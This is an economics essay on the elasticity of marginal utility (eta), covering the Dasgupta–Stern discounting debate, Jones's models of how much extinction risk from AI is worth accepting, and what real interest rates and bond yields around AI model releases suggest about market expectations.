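Dasgupta's main argument against η = 1 asks how much a society should save if it takes that value seriously. Imagine an economy in which wealth, W, includes every kind of capital, from machines to skills and ecosystems, and earns a fixed return r. Output is therefore rW. By the Ramsey rule, the best plan makes consumption grow at (r − δ)/η. Wealth has to grow at the same rate, which requires saving W(r − δ)/η each year. Dividing by output gives the best saving rate:

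(r − δ)/(ηr).

With a return of 4% and Stern's δ of 0.1%, the implied saving rate is 97.5% of output for η = 1. People would consume a fortieth of what they produced and save the rest for descendants far richer than themselves. Dasgupta called this figure "patently absurd". Britain was saving about 15% of its output at the time. The implied rate falls to 49% for η = 2, 32% for η = 3 and 24% for η = 4.

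The economist Brad DeLong replied that the model leaves out technical progress. If output grows by 3% a year without any saving, the best plan with η = 1 still has consumption growing at 3.9%, but saving has to supply only the last 0.9 percentage points. At a 4% return, that takes 0.9/4 of output, or 22.5%. Arnold Kling, who discussed the reply on Econlib, doubted that anyone could defend assuming such rapid progress. With progress of 1% a year, the same arithmetic gives a saving rate of 72.5%, which is still extreme. DeLong nevertheless agreed that the Review should have tried values of η from 1 to 5.

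Stern objected that the 97.5% result came from a very artificial model. Dasgupta agreed that the model was artificial but defended using it. He argued that a simple model is a better place to test an ethical parameter, because one cannot tell which assumption produces which result in the large computer models behind the Review. On technical progress, he replied that his model treats new knowledge as a form of capital, which people have to invest to get.

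That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison with Britain's 15%. If knowledge and skills count as wealth, then spending on schools and research counts as saving, and the true British rate was higher than the official one. The test remains good evidence that a δ near zero and an η of 1 are hard to accept together when capital is productive and progress is slow. It is much weaker evidence for any particular η. Matching a 15% saving rate would take an η of 6.5, while η = 2 gives 49%, which some readers may still find excessive. The test also does not rule out η = 1 alone, since combining it with Nordhaus's δ of 3% gives a saving rate of 25%.

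Dasgupta gave less weight to the comparison of people living on $360 and $36,000 a year, because our views about transfers between them depend partly on how those transfers would affect incentives to work.

Foreign aid raises a similar difficulty. Average consumption in rich countries was about 20 times that in poor ones, so an extra dollar would do 400 times as much good in a poor country at η = 2 and 8,000 times as much at η = 3. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that rich countries give very little aid, which is hard to reconcile with their professed concern for future victims of climate change. Dasgupta replied that rich countries are responsible for much of the climate damage, while today's poverty is partly caused by bad government and conflict, which outsiders can do little about. This may explain why people accept a duty to future victims of climate change but not to today's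 poor. But the explanation depends on responsibility, which η does not measure, so it also suggests that η cannot be inferred from attitudes to aid.

### Fitting δ and η to market returns

Nordhaus argued that economists should choose δ and η together so that the Ramsey rule reproduces observed returns and saving rates. If capital earns 4% and consumption grows by 1.3% a year, a δ of 0.1% requires an η of 3, a δ of 1.4% requires an η of 2, and a δ of 3% requires an η of about 0.8. All three pairs fit these figures, so the figures alone do not determine η. Stern's pair, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1, does not fit because it implies a return of 1.4%.

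The strength of this approach is that it accounts for the other uses of money spent on the climate. A dollar invested at 4% grows to about $50 in a century, while a dollar spent on a project that returns 1.4% produces about $4. The first investment does more for future people, provided that someone makes it and passes on the proceeds. Kling argued on Econlib that anyone who thinks market interest rates are too high should want more saving of every kind, with or without climate change.

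Market returns are a poor guide, however, when investments do damage that investors don't pay for. A coal plant can be profitable for its owners while its return to society is negative, and Dasgupta argued that this alone rules out using private returns as the social discount rate. Households also may not save according to the formula economists use to interpret their behaviour. But Dasgupta credited Nordhaus with consistency. Stern and Cline, by contrast, had taken η from studies of consumers and δ from moral philosophers, which he called "neither good economics nor good philosophy".

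Weitzman agreed with Nordhaus that the Review's discount rate was too low to describe how people behave, but thought that uncertainty might justify strong action anyway. Suppose the right rate is either Stern's 1.4% or Weitzman's 6%, with equal probability. A policymaker should average the present values that the two rates give. At 6%, a benefit a century away is worth almost nothing, so nearly all of its expected value comes from the possibility that 1.4% is right. The single rate that gives the same expected value is about 2.1% for a benefit 100 years away and 1.7% for one 200 years away, well below the 3.7% average of the two rates. Weitzman also stressed the small chance of catastrophic warming, which could matter more than any choice of δ.

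The calculation assumes that growth, though unknown, will stay the same for centuries, and Dasgupta saw no reason for this restriction. Large uncertainty is also a problem for Dasgupta's own remedy of raising η. With δ = 0, mean growth of 2% and a standard deviation of 10%, the formula with precautionary saving gives a discount rate of 2% at η = 2 and −2.5% at η = 5. Raising η would then increase the sacrifice required of the present generation, when the aim was to reduce it. Dasgupta acknowledged that large uncertainties create such ethical paradoxes in the standard approach, and found none of the available solutions entirely satisfactory.

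## What eta changes in judgments about AI, extinction risk and interest rates

### Valuing extinction

Transformative AI is AI that would greatly speed up economic growth or, if it went wrong, could cause human extinction. The Ramsey rule cannot determine how much extinction risk is worth taking, because its ηg term discounts extra consumption for richer people but not the value of their lives.

An analyst who wants to value extinction therefore has to add up total utility, which requires a zero point. If death counts as zero and η exceeds 1, the isoelastic formula alone ranks every life below death, because C^(1−η)/(1−η) is always negative. Economists fix this by adding a constant, ū. Because the constant has no effect on marginal utility, they cannot estimate it from data on saving, taxes or asset prices, and have to use what people will give up to avoid dying.

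In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) derives the value of a year of life from American estimates of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times annual consumption per person ($40,000). With η = 2, δ = 0 and growth of 2% a year, a year of life a century from now is about 14% more valuable than a year today, even though an extra dollar will be worth only about 1/55 as much.

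### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose that an AI raises consumption per person by g = 10% for each year society runs it, with a yearly risk h = 1% of killing everyone. To keep the model simple, Jones treats the growth and the risk as immediate, so that survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. After T years of running the AI, expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−hT)·u(c), where c = c₀·e^(gT).

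One more year costs h·u(c) in expected lost life and adds g·c·u′(c) through higher consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal:

u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = g/h.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and the right side is 10, so society runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on η. If c is consumption relative to today's level, the left side equals 6 + ln c at η = 1 and 7c − 1 at η = 2. Consumption must therefore grow 55-fold for the left side to reach 10 at η = 1, but only by 57% at η = 2.

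| η | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13.5 | 3.8-fold | 13% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

Jones reports the results for η of 1, 2 and 3, and the other rows follow from the same rule. The British Treasury currently uses an η of 1, and its reviewers proposed 1.25. At 2% growth, that increase raises the discount rate by half a percentage point, but in Jones's model it cuts the acceptable chance of extinction from 33% to 13%.

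If η is 0.9 or less, society never stops using AI, because utility grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks. Expected welfare rises without limit while extinction becomes almost certain. Jones finds a related result unappealing: if η is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. These results are a reason to doubt the formula at extreme levels of wealth, whatever η is at ordinary levels. Even the result for η = 1 assumes that η stays constant up to 55 times American consumption, far beyond any data.

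η has no influence on whether a society with an η of 1 or more should start. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the best choice is not to run the AI at all. Jones stresses that both risk figures are made up, and nobody knows the true one to within a factor of two.

People will also disagree because their incomes differ. At η = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. That person would want to run the AI for about 11 years, compared with 4.5 for the average American.

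### If AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality may also fall by half. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting. The row for an eta of 1.5 is calculated from Jones's formula.

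| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At η = 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because utility has an upper limit and Americans are already fairly close to it. That limit does not apply to the gains from longer lives. Jones in effect discounts future years of life at 2%, with 1% for time and 1% for mortality. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. A 25% risk of extinction would cancel that gain, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25% at any η.

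That 25% depends on several debatable assumptions. Jones assumes that the birth rate stays the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Finally, he compares only using the AI now with never using it, although waiting until it is safer may be better than either.

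Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model, depending on what happens to mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at η = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same. If mortality halves, it rises from 30% to 91%, because the lower rate hardly discounts the gains from faster population growth.

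The division around η = 1 also appears in other models. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, let the risk of extinction rise with consumption. When η is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk however much AI speeds up growth. When η is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and how much depends heavily on the growth rate.

### Paying for safety

Jones returned to the subject in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). The value-of-life figures in the earlier paper suggest that η matters less for deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk. A life worth $10 million is worth 250 years' consumption, so removing a 0.1% risk of death is worth about a quarter of a year's consumption at the margin. Because each dollar given up hurts more than the last, a person would pay somewhat less than that, up to 22% of one year's consumption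 at η = 1, 20% at η = 2 and 18% at η = 3. The differences grow with the size of the risk. To remove a 1% risk, the same person would pay up to 92%, 71% or 59%, respectively.

η matters more for how this willingness changes as people get richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell study a society whose technology makes it both richer and more dangerous, and which can give up consumption for safety. Under their conditions the yearly risk first rises and then falls, because extra consumption becomes less valuable and survival more so. Jones's formula shows how strongly η affects this. If consumption doubles, the value of a year of life goes from 6 years' consumption to 6.7 at η = 1, but to 13 at η = 2 and 25.5 at η = 3.

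A high η is therefore a reason to refuse a gamble on AI today and to expect a richer society to spend more on avoiding such gambles. But that expectation holds only if safety can be bought and governments choose to buy it.

### The argument from real interest rates

Jones's models concern what society should do, while Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, study what investors expect society to do. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so either belief should raise real interest rates, the first through ηg and the second through δ. With δ = 1% and η = 1, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 2% when growth is 1%, and 31% when growth is 30%, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI.

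They prefer interest rates to share prices, partly because extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth might or might not make them more valuable. If profits grow in line with consumption, a share's price is proportional to 1/(r − g), and r − g equals δ + (η − 1)g, so faster growth raises share prices when η is below 1 and lowers them when it is above 1.

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth by comparing changes in 10-year real interest rates with changes in professional forecasts of growth, using data from up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, with an average of 0.53. In the standard model, this coefficient is an estimate of η. It is lower than most other estimates, probably in part because survey forecasts are a noisy measure of what investors expect, which pulls the coefficient towards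 zero. Expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates.

In the June 2026 revision of the paper, real rates still rise with expected growth. But the main regressions in the 2023 version exclude any change in expected growth of more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys. They are good evidence about ordinary growth but provide little evidence about growth of 30%.

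The evidence on how extinction risk affects saving comes from individuals' risk of death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but people who expect only their own death may still save for their children, a motive that expecting extinction would remove.

### How much eta matters for a 30-year bond

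In the standard model, the price of a bond that pays one unit of consumption in 30 years is the expected value of e^(−30δ)·(C₃₀/C₀)^(−η). For δ of 1% and normal consumption growth of 1.5% a year, the table shows the bond's normal yield and how many percentage points each change in expectations adds to it.

| Expectation | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth (yield) | 1.75% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
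| Growth certain to be 1 point higher from now on | +0.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| 10% chance of 30% growth from year 10 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 50% chance of 30% growth from year 10 | +2.1 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| 50% chance of extinction in year 10 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 |

If growth is certain to rise modestly, the effect on interest rates is proportional to η. If there is only a chance of explosive growth, η hardly matters. Consumption in the rich outcome would be about 470 times today's, so an extra unit would be almost worthless at any of these values of η. The bond's price then depends almost entirely on the outcome without explosive growth, so a 50% chance of explosive growth roughly halves the price. A 50% chance of extinction has the same effect, so bond prices cannot be used to tell which of the two investors expect.

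These effects are much smaller than the Ramsey rule would predict from average growth. In the 50% case, growth averages 11% over the 30 years, so the rule would give a yield of 12% at η = 1. The correct yield is 4.8%, because people still save in case they stay poor. A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the yield by only about a third of a percentage point, which would be hard to notice.

Real interest rates are high by recent standards. The US 10-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and the 30-year rate was about 2.95% on 24 September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). In March, when the 30-year rate was 2.75%, Halperin called it the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). In the same interview, he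 argued that such rates are evidence against a confident market forecast of 30% growth in the next decade or two, but that growth of 5% would be hard to detect.

The bond example supports this cautious reading and shows why a more exact one fails. At η = 1, the normal yield is 2.5%, so an actual yield of 2.95% leaves 0.45 points to attribute to AI, equivalent to about a 13% chance of explosive growth from year 10. At η = 1.3, the normal yield roughly equals the actual one, leaving nothing to attribute to AI. At η = 2, the normal yield is a full point above the actual one. Uncertainty about η therefore has little effect on estimates of how far AI would raise rates, but a large effect on estimates of what rates would be without it.

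Looking at changes in rates avoids this problem, but rates change for many reasons. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the real rate that investors expect in the long run, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Their four estimates of this rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total over the days around AI model releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise since 2020, but most of it remains unexplained.

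### Could AI lower interest rates?

AI could also make some people poorer, and that risk gives them a reason to save. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of explosive growth and a 10% chance that AI leaves them with half the consumption they would otherwise have in 30 years. At η = 1 the two possibilities cancel out, and the yield on a 30-year bond does not change. At η = 2 the yield falls by 0.6 percentage points, and at η = 3 by 1.6. A higher η barely changes the effect of the boom, because extra consumption in a boom is worth almost nothing even at η = 1, but it greatly strengthens the incentive to save against a loss.

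Chow and colleagues accept that growth raises interest rates only if it lowers the expected marginal utility of consumption. They note that new kinds of goods, or a desire to keep up with others, could keep marginal utility high even as people get richer. Neither would stop a fear of extinction from raising rates.

Bond interest rates depend on the expected future consumption of the people who buy bonds, which may differ from the average. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI shifts wealth to the owners of risky assets. Growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If bond buyers expect to lose their wages and own few shares, their expected consumption growth, g in the Ramsey rule, may be negative, and a higher η then lowers the rate.

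Competition for wealth could have the opposite effect. If owning capital will determine who benefits from AI's work, people may accept a low return on capital to own more of it. Lenders give up that advantage, so they would demand a higher interest rate. The direction of the effect depends on who expects to gain and what they can buy today.

Uncertainty can also weaken the link without reversing it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers expected long-term growth of about 7% from investment in AI, with large risks around that figure. It uses Epstein–Zin preferences, which allow risk aversion and η to differ, and sets risk aversion at 3 and η at 1. In its model, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, whereas the simple Ramsey rule would imply a rise of several points.

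The most direct evidence comes from the July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which examined US government bond yields around 30 release dates for major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with random dates from the same years to test whether chance could explain this. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the p-value was 0.039 for changes from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, and 0.132 for a window twice as long.

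They then divided the releases by whether users of the forecasting website Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI around the release. The declines came mainly from the 17 releases where they did, and yields showed no significant change around the other 13. This pattern makes chance a less likely explanation, but 30 events in three years is a small sample, and many of their windows overlap.

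In the standard model with η = 2, the average decline corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth. With η = 1, the fall would have to be twice as large. The decline could instead correspond to a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters), whatever the value of η. Over 30 releases, the totals would be about 1.5 points of growth at η = 2, or 2.9 points of yearly probability. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

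Their interpretation has changed since 2025. In the September 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, they used the standard model and interpreted the falling yields as a sign of lower expected growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) summed up the answer to the title's question as "No". In the 2026 version, they conclude that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously, and that yields could fall even while investors expect faster growth. Maresca's model describes one way this could happen. If that is right, low real rates are weaker evidence against transformative AI than Chow and colleagues suggest.

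Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer an explanation that does not involve η. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the American government more likely to honour its debts in full. Good news about AI would then make government bonds safer, and investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the price of insurance against an American default, which should fall when the debt becomes safer. Around the AI releases, the price mostly moved no more than on randomly chosen dates.
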